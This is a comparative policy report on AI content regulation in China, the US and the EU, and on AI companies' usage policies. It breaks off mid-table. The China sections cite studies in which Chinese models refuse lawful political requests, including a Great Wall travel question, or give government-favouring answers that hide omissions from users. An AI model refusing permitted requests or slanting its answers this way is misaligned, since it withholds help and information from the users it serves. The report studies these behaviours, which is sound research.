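Chinese AI companies have to deal with forbidden content before they offer a model to the public, whereas platforms in India have three hours to remove a post after an official notice. The main Chinese rules are the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services, which took effect on 15 August 2023. Parts of them are worded much like Article 58.

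### Old categories for a new technology

Article 4 of the Interim Measures requires providers and users of generative AI to uphold "core socialist values", the Communist Party's official list of virtues, which includes patriotism and harmony. It also forbids inciting "subversion of state power", as worded in Sidley's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023). Pan and Xu, in *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*, also quote bans on "harming the nation's image" and "undermining national unity and social stability".

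The ban on subversion covers only content that incites it, much as the Soviet agitation clause required a call to action. The ban on harming the nation's image doesn't require incitement, and is so broad that it could cover an accurate account of a mining disaster.

Most of these bans predate 2023. Ge Chen, a law professor at Durham University, wrote the China chapter of a study led by Calvet-Bademunt, Mchangama and Anzabi (2025). He finds the same bans on subversion and on undermining national unity in the National Security Law of 2015 and the Cybersecurity Law of 2017, and similar ones in the 2022 rules on recommendation algorithms. *Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models* (2026), which tests models on Taiwan's sovereignty, identifies the 2020 provisions on online content as another earlier source.

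The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator, published a draft of the Measures in April 2023. The draft required AI content to embody core socialist values and forbade messages that would overturn the socialist system, according to Hong Kong Free Press' *China seeks to regulate AI technology demands content reflect core socialist values* (2023). McKay observed in *China Issues Rules for Generative AI, Mandating Adherence to 'Socialist Values'* that the final text was more supportive of industry in tone. The final text also exempts companies and research bodies that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the public in mainland China, according to AGORA's translation, *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*. On their face, the Measures therefore do not oblige a Chinese company to censor a service that it offers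 only to foreigners.

### From "national image" to a question bank

A national standard, in force since 1 November 2025, supplies much of the detail engineers need to test a model for harm to the nation's image. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, published an English version as *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2026). Three companies subject to the standard, Alibaba Cloud, Baidu and DeepSeek, helped draft it, along with a research institute of the Ministry of Public Security.

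The standard lists 31 risks. Eight come under "socialist core values" and largely repeat Article 4. Nine concern discrimination, and the rest cover commercial wrongs, violations of individual rights, and inaccurate or useless answers in fields such as medicine. Four of the five groups end with a catch-all, such as "Other content prohibited by laws and administrative regulations." Conventus Law's *The Basic Requirements for the Security of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* compared a similar list in an earlier draft with the existing provisions on internet content. The two generally matched, though the draft was sometimes more detailed and omitted some prohibitions.

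The main thresholds are these:

| Item | Threshold | Place in the standard |
|---|---|---|
| Source of training data | Reject it if more than 5% of the content is illegal or "unhealthy" | Main text |
| Model's answers | At least 90% free of all 31 risks | Main text |
| Users' questions | Refuse those that are "obviously extreme" or obviously induce illegal or unhealthy content; answer all others | Main text |
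| Keyword library | At least 10,000 entries, with weekly updates | Reference appendix |
| Test questions for checking answers | At least 2,000, with monthly updates | Reference appendix |
| Questions the model should refuse | At least 500; it must refuse 95% or more | Reference appendix |
| Questions the model should not refuse | At least 500; it may refuse 5% or less | Reference appendix |

The appendix gives assessors methods "for Reference", so its figures are less binding than those in the main text. CSET also doubts how far the authorities can enforce the stricter requirements while Chinese companies compete so fiercely. But according to its introduction, the standard supports filing and evaluation, so a company that wants approval has good reason to meet the figures.

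The keyword library leaves companies a lot of freedom. The standard requires at least 200 keywords for each of the eight political risks and at least 100 for each of the nine kinds of discrimination, or 2,500 in total. A company has to choose another 7,500 or so by its own judgement. It also has to update the library every week, so what is banned in practice can change weekly without any change to Article 4. The standard's transparency rules do not require companies to disclose their keywords.

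More surprisingly, the rules also limit how often a model may refuse. Assessors draw at least 300 questions from each of the two refusal banks, one of questions the model should refuse and one of questions it should answer. In a sample of 300, the model must refuse at least 285 questions from the first bank and no more than 15 from the second. A company therefore cannot pass by training its model to refuse everything that mentions China. The second bank must include at least 20 questions each on subjects such as China's political system, its history and its "heroic martyrs". However, a company that builds its own bank can fill the history quota with questions about the Tang dynasty.

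Article 17 of the Interim Measures requires any service able to shape public opinion or mobilise society to undergo a security assessment and file with the CAC before release. By November 2025, 611 services and 306 apps had registered, according to CEIAS's *Chinese LLMs and the spillover effects of political alignment*. Checks continue afterwards. Pan and Xu describe a CAC campaign from April to July 2025 in which the company BaiChuan dropped "questionable data sources" and other companies improved their blocking of politically sensitive and pornographic content. Violators face penalties under the cybersecurity and data laws.

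### A question about 1989

*Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) uses 30 neutrally worded questions to measure how closely models follow the Chinese government's positions. One is "Can you explain the events at Tiananmen Square during 1989?" That June, the army killed large numbers of people while suppressing pro-democracy protests in Beijing. Companies do not have to publish their question banks, so the following example reconstructs how a compliance officer might handle the question under the standard.

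She starts with the legal categories. Neither the question nor a factual answer would incite anyone, so "subversion" fits badly. But an honest answer would describe soldiers shooting civilians, which could easily count as harming the national image or undermining social stability. The standard lists both as political risks and requires 200 keywords for each. The name of the square together with the year is an obvious candidate.

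Next she has to choose a question bank. Under the main text, models should refuse only what is obviously extreme or obviously induces illegal or unhealthy content, and they should not refuse questions about history. On a plain reading, a neutral question about 1989 belongs in the bank of questions to answer. If she puts it there, though, the model has to answer it, and a truthful answer may count against the 90% threshold. The refusal bank is much safer for the company. Engineers then train the model on similar questions, test it again and perhaps add a filter to catch what the training missed.

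A model can also pass by answering with the official version. Albergotti (2026) reports in *Censorship in Chinese AI models can be undone, new research shows* that when the American company CTGT tested DeepSeek's V4 Flash on sensitive subjects including Tiananmen, the model either refused or gave answers that favoured the Chinese government. Answers that favour the government satisfy the limit on refusals, but they tell users less than an open refusal would, since users may not notice that anything is missing.

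In this example, the officer's choice of bank decided the outcome. The law did not mention 1989, and the word "obviously" in the standard favoured answering. A user who gets a refusal cannot look up that choice or appeal against it.

### How often Chinese models refuse

Pan and Xu asked nine models 145 questions about Chinese politics, in most cases in 100 separate conversations each. They took the questions from events censored on Chinese social media, Human Rights Watch reports and Wikipedia pages that China had blocked. When asked in Chinese, BaiChuan refused 60% of the time, DeepSeek about 36%, Ernie Bot 32% and ChatGLM 10%. The five models from outside China refused between 0% and 2.8% of the time. The gap was much smaller on 30 less sensitive questions, so weaker technology is unlikely to explain most of it.

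ChatGLM, the Chinese model that refused least often, was also the only one released before the Interim Measures took effect. This is consistent with the rules having increased refusals, but ChatGLM is a single model with academic origins, and Pan and Xu rightly draw no causal conclusion from it.

Three of their four Chinese models date from 2023. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears*, tested newer versions of Doubao, DeepSeek, Qwen and Kimi with 216 political requests, all for help with lawful and non-violent activity. Each request came in three versions that differed only in the names of the cities and the government. The same petition might concern Beijing, Washington or an invented town. These are the refusal rates of the four Chinese models in English:

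| Request | Share refused |
|---|---|
| Set in China | 86.1% |
| Set in a foreign country | 24.0% |
| Set in a fictional place | 28.5% |
| Criticises the government, no organising | 41.7% |
| Criticises the government and organises others | 65.7% |
| Supports the government, no organising | 23.6% |
| Supports the government and organises others | 53.7% |

(The last four rows average over all three settings, so the rates for China alone were probably higher.)

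General caution about politics would not explain why a model treats Beijing so differently from Washington. American models showed a smaller gap of the same kind. *What a Model Refuses* compared political requests with equally harmful non-political ones, but it could not show that the extra refusals by Chinese models as a group were specifically political.

The rows on criticism are the most relevant to whether the bans expand beyond their stated targets. Earlier research on Chinese social media found that censors left much criticism of the government online and focused on posts that could help people organise. The models also refuse requests about organising most often, even when the organising supports the government, but they refuse many requests for plain criticism too. They can apparently distinguish the two. When the researchers asked the models to classify requests instead of fulfilling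 them, the three that never declined the task labelled criticism as non-organising 95.2% of the time.

Liu and colleagues suggest that companies may refuse too much because a forbidden answer can bring a penalty, while an unnecessary refusal usually has little consequence for them. They cannot rule out the influence of training data or of safety training on other subjects. If liability is the cause, the standard's 5% ceiling does little to offset it, perhaps because the bank of questions to answer contains no requests to criticise the government.

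Counting only refusals also understates the censorship. In Chinese, 23% of the models' political answers deflected the request, for example by sending the user to official channels, compared with 2% in English.

Chinese models differ from one another too. *InfoOps Bench* (2026), a test of whether models will help with information operations, found that DeepSeek V4 Flash complied with 96% of requests involving benign claims but only 18% of those involving claims critical of China. This 78-point drop was the largest among 19 models from several countries. DeepSeek V4 Pro's compliance dropped by 55 points.

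DeepSeek refused when Pan and Xu asked it for travel advice about the Mutianyu section of the Great Wall, possibly because nearby rock inscriptions praise Mao Zedong. Regulators are unlikely to have wanted it to refuse such a request.

### Do the refusals travel?

Many Chinese companies publish their models' weights, the learned numbers that let anyone run a copy. A copy keeps the behaviour learned in training but doesn't include any filter on the company's own servers. *Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models* notes that Chinese developers use both training and filters to control what their models say.

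*R1dacted* (2025) collected more than 10,000 prompts that DeepSeek's R1 model censored and traced the censorship to the model itself. The censorship also carried over, imperfectly, to smaller models trained on R1's outputs, a process called distillation. But *Auditing Proprietary Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) found an exception in a copy of R1 hosted by Amazon Web Services. On 100 questions about subjects sensitive in China, R1's answers differed clearly from those of mostly Western models, while the Amazon copy's answers did not. On American political subjects, the two versions of R1 were nearly indistinguishable. Amazon's copy may have run with different settings or filters, but the audit did not determine the cause.

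CAISI, the U.S. government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, measured how often models agree with Communist Party talking points, rather than how often they refuse to answer. Kimi K2 Thinking, whose weights are public, agreed with about 26% of them in Chinese and 7% in English. In an earlier CAISI test, DeepSeek V3.1 repeated misleading party claims in 12% of Chinese answers and 5% of English ones, against 2–3% for American models, according to TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers*. The testers ran the weights themselves, so DeepSeek's servers cannot have caused these results. CAISI belongs to a government that is competing with China in AI, but the figures it reported are modest. The scores from the two tests are not directly comparable.

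Companies that build on these models may lose the censorship without trying. CTGT distilled a new model from DeepSeek V4 Flash and compared the two on 152 pairs of prompts. The new model did not inherit the censorship, though Albergotti notes that the experiment covered only one pair of models and did not show why the censorship failed to carry over. So some political restrictions reach users whom the Interim Measures were never meant to cover, but how many do depends on the host and on what the next developer does with the model.

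### Is any of this expansion?

Political speech was a stated target from the first draft, so a chatbot's refusal to discuss the 1989 Tiananmen crackdown does not count as expansion under the five-part test. The categories of banned content also hardly changed between the 2023 Measures and the 2025 standard.

Officials defend the rules as a balance between development and security. Article 3 of the Measures gives the two equal weight and provides for "tolerant and cautious" supervision, in AGORA's translation. The standard's introduction says that generative AI brings new risks and needs a safety baseline. That argument is reasonable up to a point, since the listed risks include privacy violations, discrimination and the promotion of terrorism, which governments elsewhere also worry about.

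In the study by Calvet-Bademunt and colleagues, Ge Chen writes that officials read phrases such as "public order" and "social morality" expansively, and that the system amounts to anticipatory censorship without independent oversight. He adds that no Chinese court has ever weighed the constitution's guarantee of free speech against competing interests in a judgment. A petitioner like Shreya Singhal would have nowhere to bring her challenge in China. Chen's evidence is stronger on how broad the rules were at the outset than on whether they have expanded since.

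The keyword libraries may well reflect increasingly broad readings of the bans, but outsiders cannot show this without dated copies of the libraries. The refusal studies do not help much because they used different models and different questions. Even the 2025 campaign is ambiguous evidence, since more accurate blocking could mean fewer wrongful blocks as well as more correct ones.

The evidence for anticipatory expansion is better. Under the standard, models should answer every question that is not obviously extreme or obviously meant to produce illegal or unhealthy content. A model that will not help with a lawful petition in support of the government, or with a trip to the Great Wall, refuses more than the standard requires. Company staff who expect a CAC audit probably chose this extra caution, although training data may account for some of it.

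There has been contraction too, on paper at least. The Measures exempt services not offered to the mainland public, and the standard limits refusals.

### Companion AI becomes a category

The clearest growth came through new rules. On 15 July 2026, the CAC and four other government bodies brought in measures for AI that simulates a human personality in what Xinhua's *China introduces rules to rein in AI companion bots* (2026) calls "sustained emotional interaction". Guo's *人工智能拟人化互动服务管理新规施行* (2026), a state-media report from the day the measures took effect, lists six kinds of banned activity. Subversion and harm to national security, honour and interests come first. Others, such as encouraging suicide, are familiar from AI safety debates. But the measures also forbid pleasing users excessively, inducing emotional dependence that damages users' real relationships, and manipulating users emotionally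 into unreasonable decisions.

China's rules on human-like AI interaction services openly expand regulation through their text, and for a stated reason. Xinhua cites a 2025 survey of more than 8,500 minors in which over 20% said they wanted to chat only with AI, not with real people. Providers must remind users to reflect on their use after two hours of continuous use, and must step in when someone is in extreme distress. According to Hong Kong China News Agency's *中國施行AI擬人互動服務管理辦法* (2026), the rules exclude customer service, question answering, work assistants, education and research, as long as they involve no sustained emotional interaction.

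That exclusion is a real limit, but "excessively" is a vague basis for a prohibition. A chatbot's praise for a teenager's poem might be kind or might start a dependency, and the company has to decide which before the regulator does.

Ten days before the rules took effect, *Are we human?* (Chen, 2026) reported that ByteDance's Doubao and Alibaba's Qwen were about to disable customised agents, the chatbot characters that users set up for themselves. *China's AI companion rules force Doubao, Qwen shutdowns* (Stanciuc, 2026) described the same withdrawals. By 15 July, Tencent's Yuanbao had also announced a suspension. These withdrawals matched the rules' target if the agents were mostly virtual boyfriends and girlfriends. But if many were homework helpers or translators, which the rules exclude, the companies had extended the rules beyond their target on a large scale before the regulator could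 have punished anyone under them.

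## AI content laws in the United States and the European Union

Chinese companies have no court that would strike down a content rule. In California, a federal judge blocked most of a new law on AI election content fifteen days after a satirist sued over it and a second new law on the subject. The satirist's lawyers at the Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute filed the suit minutes after the governor signed both laws, according to their page *Kohls v. Bonta*.

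### California's election deepfake laws

Governor Gavin Newsom signed both laws on 17 September 2024. Legislators said they wanted to protect free and fair elections. In their findings, they cited robocalls that used a fake Joe Biden voice to urge people in New Hampshire not to vote in that year's primary.

The first law, AB 2839, covered much more than robocalls. It applied to audio and visual media that someone had deliberately created or altered by digital means, and that a reasonable person would wrongly take for an authentic record. Such "materially deceptive" media broke the law in two main situations:

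- They showed a candidate doing or saying something that never happened, and were "reasonably likely to harm" the candidate's reputation or electoral prospects.
- They showed an election official, a voting machine, a ballot or a polling place, and were reasonably likely to "falsely undermine confidence" in the result.

Anyone who received such a video could sue, even if the defendant had only reposted it. Satirists could protect themselves by labeling the video as manipulated.

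The companion law, AB 2655, required large platforms to remove or label similar content around elections. Platforms also had to accept removal requests from anyone, as Goldman (2024) points out in *Court Enjoins California’s Anti-Political Deepfakes Law*.

The satirist, Christopher Kohls, had posted a video on 26 July 2024, labelled as parody, in which an AI-generated voice of Kamala Harris called herself "the ultimate diversity hire". Newsom soon denounced the video on X and endorsed laws against some kinds of political satire, according to the Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute. Legislators had introduced AB 2839 in February, so they did not write it in response to Kohls, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Judge blocks California law that targeted deepfake campaign ads* (2024). But his lawyers say the legislature, in coordination with Newsom's office, later replaced an exemption for satire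 with the labelling requirement.

If Newsom's response counts as part of the law's stated target, using the law against Kohls would not have been expansion, because the governor had publicly supported banning such videos. The better complaint is that the text was too broad and vague from the start. Even the state's lawyers had trouble applying it. In 2024 they told the court that a voter could have mistaken the Harris video for a real one. They later argued that the law did not cover the plaintiffs' humorous work because it did not pretend to be an authentic record. At a hearing in August 2025, the court asked whether the law covered the Harris video, and the state's lawyer took no position.

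Judge John Mendez struck the law down on 29 August 2025. In the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California's *Order Granting Plaintiffs’ Motion for Summary Judgment* (2025), he objected that it discriminated by viewpoint, since it banned deepfakes that hurt a candidate but allowed ones that flattered her. The state therefore had to show that the law served a compelling interest in the least restrictive way. Mendez accepted that the state had a compelling interest, and he accepted research suggesting that deepfakes can change how people vote. But he thought the state could have written a narrower law that banned only false statements about when, where or how to vote, or that let only candidates who had suffered actual harm sue. He also preferred fact-checking and counter-speech, although the state's expert said that deepfakes spread too quickly for a government to counteract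 them.

Discussing vagueness, Mendez gave the example of an AI-generated video in which a candidate calls for open borders. The video might please her supporters and repel other voters, so nobody could say in advance whether it would harm her electoral prospects. He called the law's scope "so elastic that it penalizes wholesale categories of speech".

His argument is convincing for "electoral prospects", which depend on how thousands of voters will react. It is weaker for "reputation", because juries in defamation cases have judged harm to reputation for centuries. A ban that mentioned only reputation might have survived the vagueness objection, though it would still have discriminated by viewpoint.

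The exemption for labelled satire did not save the law either. Mendez wrote that a compulsory disclaimer "would kill the joke", and the required label was so large that in many cases it would have filled the whole screen.

AB 2655 failed in court for a different reason. Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, a federal law of 1996, generally prevents states from treating online services as the publishers of what their users post. The court's *Order and Final Judgment and Permanent Injunction as to AB 2655* (2025) held that Section 230 overrode AB 2655, and barred California from enforcing AB 2655 against the platforms X and Rumble. Mendez did not decide whether AB 2655 was vague, and a clear law requiring the same removals would presumably have failed too, so the ruling is not evidence about vagueness.

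California appealed the AB 2655 judgment to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, on 19 September 2025. Alliance Defending Freedom's *Answering Brief of Appellees* (2026), filed for the plaintiffs on 11 March, defends the Section 230 ruling and argues that the law is also vague, overbroad and contrary to the First Amendment. The Ninth Circuit is open to vagueness arguments. According to Cooley's *NetChoice v. Bonta* (2026), the court held a day after the brief was filed that parts of California's law on children's online services, including a ban on "dark patterns" (manipulative designs), were probably too vague.

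Both California laws were cut back before their use could expand. AB 2839 was fully in force for about two weeks, and the platform law was not due to start until January 2025. But the final order on AB 2839 protects only the three named plaintiffs, and it binds state officials, not the private citizens whom the law allowed to sue. Another satirist might still have to cite the ruling in court as a defense, as Indian defendants had to do after their Supreme Court struck down Section 66A.

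Hansen reports in *Federal judge says AI deepfake election law violates First Amendment* that in September 2026 a federal judge ruled for a political action committee that Montana had accused of breaking a similar law, the state's new one on election deepfakes.

### The Take It Down Act

Congress chose a much narrower target, sexual images published without the consent of the person shown. The Take It Down Act, which President Donald Trump signed on 19 May 2025, covers both real photographs and AI-made fakes. It creates a crime for people who publish such images and a removal duty for platforms that host them. The two parts differ a great deal in how carefully Congress drafted them. For images of adults, they compare as follows:

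| | Crime | Removal duty |
|---|---|---|
| Who is liable | A person who knowingly publishes the image | A platform that ignores a valid request |
| Fake images | Only if a reasonable person could not tell them from real ones | The request need not prove that the image meets this standard |
| Lack of consent | Prosecutors must prove it | The person shown states it in good faith |
| Nudity in a public or commercial setting | Exempt if the person exposed it voluntarily | No exemption |
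| Matters of public concern | Exempt | No exemption |
| Harm | The publisher must intend it or cause it | Not required |
| Who decides | A court | The platform, within 48 hours |
| Maximum penalty | Two years in prison | $53,088 per violation |

Suppose a news site posts a photograph of a woman who took off her shirt at a demonstration against a new law. Publishing it is not a crime, because she exposed herself voluntarily in public and the protest is a matter of public concern. She later asks a social network to remove a post containing the photograph, and she can honestly state that she never agreed to its publication. The removal duty has no exception for public events or news, so the network has a strong reason to delete the post.

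The removal duty is more overbroad than vague. The Act defines "intimate" fairly precisely, based on which body parts or sexual acts an image shows, but Congress left most of the crime's exceptions out of the removal procedure.

The legal incentives also favour removal. Under the Take It Down Act, a platform risks a large penalty if it wrongly refuses a request, but is protected from liability if it removes a lawful image in good faith. American copyright law lets a user whose post is removed send a counter-notice to get it restored, and anyone who knowingly misrepresents a post as infringing can be liable for damages. The Take It Down Act has no equivalent of these two safeguards. Platforms in India face similar incentives under that country's three-hour deadline, but the requests there come from officials, whereas requests under the American Act come from the person in the image or someone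 acting for that person.

There is a good argument for accepting some wrongful removals. A fake nude can do a teenager lasting harm within two days, and removal would usually come too late if the victim first had to prove every element of a crime. Wrongly removing news photographs does much less harm, provided it stays rare.

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer-protection agency, began enforcing the removal duty on 19 May 2026. A week earlier, it had written to major platforms to remind them of their obligations, according to the National Law Review. It opened a website for complaints about platforms that fail to act (FTC, *TAKE IT DOWN Act enforcement starts now*, 2026). It also warned twelve "nudify" websites, which generate fake nude images of real people (JURIST, *US Federal Trade Commission warns 12 ‘nudify’ websites to comply*, 2026). In its *TIDA nudify warning letter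 template*, the FTC accuses the sites of lacking a way for people to request removal, but says the letter is not a formal finding that they broke the law.

Nudify sites match the Act's stated target about as closely as any enforcement target could. But the Act mostly covers other services. Orrick's *Nonconsensual Intimate Images Online* (2026) explains that it applies to nearly every kind of website and app that hosts users' posts. Platforms must also remove known identical copies of a reported image. In India, matching identical copies seems to have caught birthday greetings that contained a politician's photograph. The risk of catching harmless posts is smaller under the Act, because a sexual image published without consent is seldom harmless in another setting.

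Critics worry that powerful people will use the removal process against ordinary criticism. In March 2025, Trump told Congress that he would use the bill for himself, saying nobody was treated worse online. He may have been joking. A mocking video of a fully clothed president would normally fall outside the Act's definition, so he could use the Act against it only if a platform failed to check or an official misread the text. The removal duty is too new to judge. Evidence of expansion would have to come from the posts that platforms delete, which cannot be identified from the FTC's penalties.

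### The order against "woke AI"

On 23 July 2025 Trump signed an executive order on the AI models that the federal government buys. According to Crowell & Moring's *In Bid to Ban “Woke AI,” White House Imposes Transparency Requirements* (2025), the order was meant to keep out models with "ideological biases or social agendas", including "diversity, equity, and inclusion". The order cited fairly specific examples. One model had changed the race or sex of historical figures in images, and another had refused to make images celebrating the achievements of white people but made them for other groups.

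The order does not ban any speech or stop companies from selling any model to private customers. But the government is a large buyer, and the order's categories can be interpreted very broadly. It requires models to be "truth-seeking", which covers historical accuracy, objectivity and admitting uncertainty. It also requires "ideological neutrality", under which developers may not deliberately build partisan or ideological judgments into a model's answers unless the user asked for those judgments or can readily see them.

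A housing agency's chatbot might be asked why Black families in a city own fewer homes than white families, and answer that banks once refused to lend in Black neighbourhoods. One official might regard this answer as historically accurate, as the first principle requires, while another might see in it a social agenda, which the second forbids. If the chatbot left out the banks, the first official could object that the answer was historically inaccurate.

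Guidance followed on 11 December 2025 from Russell Vought, director of the White House budget office. Vought (2025), in *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles*, repeats the two principles but offers no test for separating an ideological judgment from a factual one. It mostly tells agencies which documents to collect. Every vendor of a large language model must supply these:

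- the developer's usage policy
- a summary of the model, the system or its training data
- instructions for users
- a way for users to report answers that violate the principles

An agency that wants more information can ask about the hidden instructions given to the model, the kinds of output its filters block, and the results of bias tests, such as those using matched pairs of political prompts. It can also ask what the vendor changed to comply with foreign regulations. Agencies should avoid demanding especially sensitive material such as model weights.

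The guidance therefore makes compliance fairly easy to document but does not clarify what "ideological" means. A vendor can submit its documents on the first day and still have to argue over what counts as ideological as soon as a civil servant reports an answer as biased. The guidance ties termination of a contract to a refusal to take corrective action, so the vendor gets a chance to fix the problem, which limits the harm from a hostile interpretation of the term.

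Agencies had until 11 March 2026 to update their procurement rules, and that May the Department of Energy's *Unbiased AI Principles* (2026) applied the guidance to the department's own purchasing. The guidance also tells agencies to use it, where practicable, when they buy tools that generate images or voices. This extends it beyond language models, but the extension is explicit, and the order had asked for guidance on other kinds of AI. The guidance expires after two years unless the budget office renews it.

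It is too early to say whether the ban on "woke AI" has expanded. The most likely route would be anticipatory expansion. A company may prefer to adjust its model for all customers instead of maintaining a separate federal version, and it might make the model avoid subjects such as racial discrimination altogether. Proving this would require comparing a model's answers before and after a company changed it because of the ban.

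### The European Union's closed list

Article 5 of the EU's AI Act of 2024 takes the opposite approach to drafting, listing the uses of AI that it bans outright. The original list had eight entries, including social scoring, scraping facial images from the internet to build recognition databases, and inferring the emotions of workers or pupils. The bans have applied since 2 February 2025, and violations carry fines of up to €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

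The entry closest to speech is the ban on manipulation. A regulator has to establish each of the following:

1. The system uses subliminal techniques, or purposefully manipulative or deceptive ones.
2. The aim or effect is to distort people's behaviour materially, by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision.
3. Somebody takes a decision that they would not otherwise have taken.
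4. The decision causes significant harm to that person or others, or is reasonably likely to.

Suppose a companion chatbot tells a lonely man that it will "die" unless he buys an expensive upgrade. If he believes it and spends his savings, all four elements are probably present. If he spends only five euros, the harm is too small. If the chatbot instead writes him an honest but very persuasive essay against immigration, the first element is missing, even if a regulator dislikes the essay.

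"Appreciably" and "significant" are still matters of degree, and the Act's preamble says that the provider need not have intended the harm. The Soviet Supreme Court's 1927 ruling on counter-revolutionary crimes also dispensed with intent. But the European ban has several other requirements, including a manipulative technique and a link to serious harm, which prosecutors would have struggled to meet in a case against farmers for grumbling.

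The European Commission, the EU's executive, published guidelines on the bans two days after they took effect. Under the guidelines, a practice must meet every element of the manipulation ban to violate it, and lawful persuasion is distinct from manipulation. The Act's preamble likewise says that ordinary advertising is not manipulative in itself if it complies with the law. These explanations help companies, but the guidelines do not bind courts, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. The Commission could also issue broader guidelines later, which might expand how the bans are interpreted.

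Adding a new ban is much harder. The Commission must regularly review the list of bans, but it can only propose amendments to add to it, which the European Parliament and the Council, representing national governments, must both pass. The Commission can, under certain conditions, add entries itself to the Act's separate list of "high-risk" uses, which are legal but regulated.

### The "nudify" ban of 2026

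Lawmakers used the full procedure for the first time in 2026, through a bill that the Commission had proposed in November 2025 to simplify the Act. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2026) recounts that Parliament pushed for a ban on nudify apps. Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation* traces the later steps, from Parliament's negotiating position in March to the Council's adoption of the law on 29 June. The new bans have applied since 2 December 2026.

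The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) adds two bans to Article 5, one on AI systems that produce sexual images of real people without their consent and one on systems that produce child sexual abuse material. Its text and preamble limit these bans in unusual detail. The first covers only realistic depictions of an identifiable person's intimate parts or sexual activity, which excludes cartoonish images and nudes that do not show an identifiable person. A user breaks either ban only if their purpose was to produce the forbidden material, so generating an image by accident is not a violation.

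The test is looser for companies that supply AI systems. A company is liable if it intended its system to make such material. It can also be liable if the system's design makes such output foreseeable and reproducible without significant technical modification, and the company lacks "reasonable and adequate" safeguards. The preamble ties adequacy to the state of the art, so a filter that satisfies regulators this December may be considered inadequate in two years, even if the text of the law stays the same.

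AlgorithmWatch's *Perspectives on Article 5 AI Omnibus* (2026) warned in April that a ban could go beyond its aim, especially for open-source AI, whose developers cannot supervise how people use their copies. The group wanted protection for developers who take reasonable precautions but whose systems are misused by others. The final law partly provides this, since which corrective measures count as reasonable depends in part on how the developer released the system, including whether the release was open-source.

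So the closed list grew, but through textual expansion, with public votes and a clear record of what lawmakers added. It is impossible to tell after a few days whether the new bans will themselves expand. Few honest users are likely to face fines, given the purpose requirement. It is more likely that image generators will refuse all nudity, including anatomy drawings and figure studies. The same regulation loosened other parts of the Act. It narrowed the definition of a "safety component", which helps decide whether a system counts as high-risk, and postponed the main duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 or August 2028.

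### "Systemic risk"

Elsewhere, the AI Act uses a far more open category, "systemic risks", which companies that provide the most capable general-purpose models must assess and reduce. The Act defines these as risks that are specific to such models' high-impact capabilities and have a significant impact on the EU market, because of the models' reach or because of foreseeable negative effects on public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or "society as a whole". The effects must also be able to spread at scale.

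Free-speech advocates object that this could reach lawful speech. Their best evidence is the Act's preamble, whose examples of systemic risk include the dissemination of "illegal, false, or discriminatory content". Much false content is legal. A company worried about fines might therefore train its model to avoid a disputed claim about vaccines or migration, even though a newspaper could print it.

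Defenders of the Act can reply that it does not prohibit any statement, and that a preamble cannot create a duty by itself. The duty also falls on a small number of companies, for risks that come from unusually capable models, and a chatbot's mistaken opinion about migration hardly needs frontier capabilities. The EU's voluntary code of practice, finished in July 2025, supports this narrower reading. It names four systemic risks that signatories must always examine:

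- help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons
- loss of human control over AI
- cyberattacks
- "harmful manipulation" of large populations or important decision-makers

A first draft in November 2024 mentioned large-scale misinformation and loss of trust in the media. The final code dropped both, which narrowed the category in that respect. The list is still open, because companies that sign must also look for other systemic risks, and the headings for that search are again broad, such as fundamental rights and society as a whole.

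The reply is stronger as a reading of the law than as a prediction of how companies will behave. The Act's separate duty to mark AI-generated content provides a small example of the risk. An August 2026 article in *deepfakes*, a collection of posts by Masnick, Beadon and colleagues on the technology site Techdirt, argues that Anthropic's new text watermark looks broader than the Act requires, though for understandable reasons. A watermark does not stop anyone speaking, but anticipatory expansion starts when companies choose to do more than the law requires.

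The Commission has been able to fine providers of general-purpose models only since 2 August 2026, so it is too early to judge the systemic-risk duty. Companies' risk assessments will be the first place to look for expansion, particularly if they begin to list lawful political claims as risks to society.

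## The usage policies of Anthropic and OpenAI, 2021–2026

The European Union took more than a year to propose, pass and apply its ban on nudify apps. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, published a rewrite of its usage policy on 21 October 2026, and the new rules applied to its customers thirty days later. The changelog in OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026) lists fourteen revisions since February 2021. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has rewritten its policy at least three times since September 2023.

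Old versions of these policies are still available, so anyone can check what changed. Both companies have loosened some bans and tightened others, and nearly all the visible change came from rewriting the text.

### From approval to monitoring

In 2021, OpenAI decided case by case which applications developers could build on its models. In the first entry in its changelog, it clarified that developers could not build tweet or Instagram generators. OpenAI stopped requiring approval of applications in October 2022 and registration that November, then switched to automated and manual monitoring.

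This gave developers a lot of freedom, since they no longer had to ask permission. But they could no longer find out in advance what OpenAI thought of their plans. OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2023), dated 15 February, merged the separate rules into one list of very short bans, such as "Fraudulent or deceptive activity".

### Six categories compared

The table below starts from that list and from Anthropic's *Acceptable Use Policy* (2023), which took effect in September 2023. Most of the later wording comes from Anthropic's *Usage Policy* (2024), its announcement *Usage policy update* (2025), and OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2025). The newest versions are OpenAI's of 20 November 2026 and Anthropic's *Usage Policy*, which ConductAtlas dates to 12 November 2026. "By" means the wording had changed by that version, but it may have changed in an earlier revision.

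| Category | Company | Wording in 2023 | Later changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Political content | Anthropic | Businesses: no "political advocacy or lobbying" | 2024, widened: all users, any "issue or position". 2025, narrowed: "deceptive or disruptive" uses and voter targeting |
| | OpenAI | "Political campaigning or lobbying" | By 2025, widened: election interference, "demobilization activities" |
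| Weapons and military use | Anthropic | "Design, market, help distribute or utilize weapons" | 2024, exception: some government contracts. By 2026, widened: "targeting, fire control, or engagement" |
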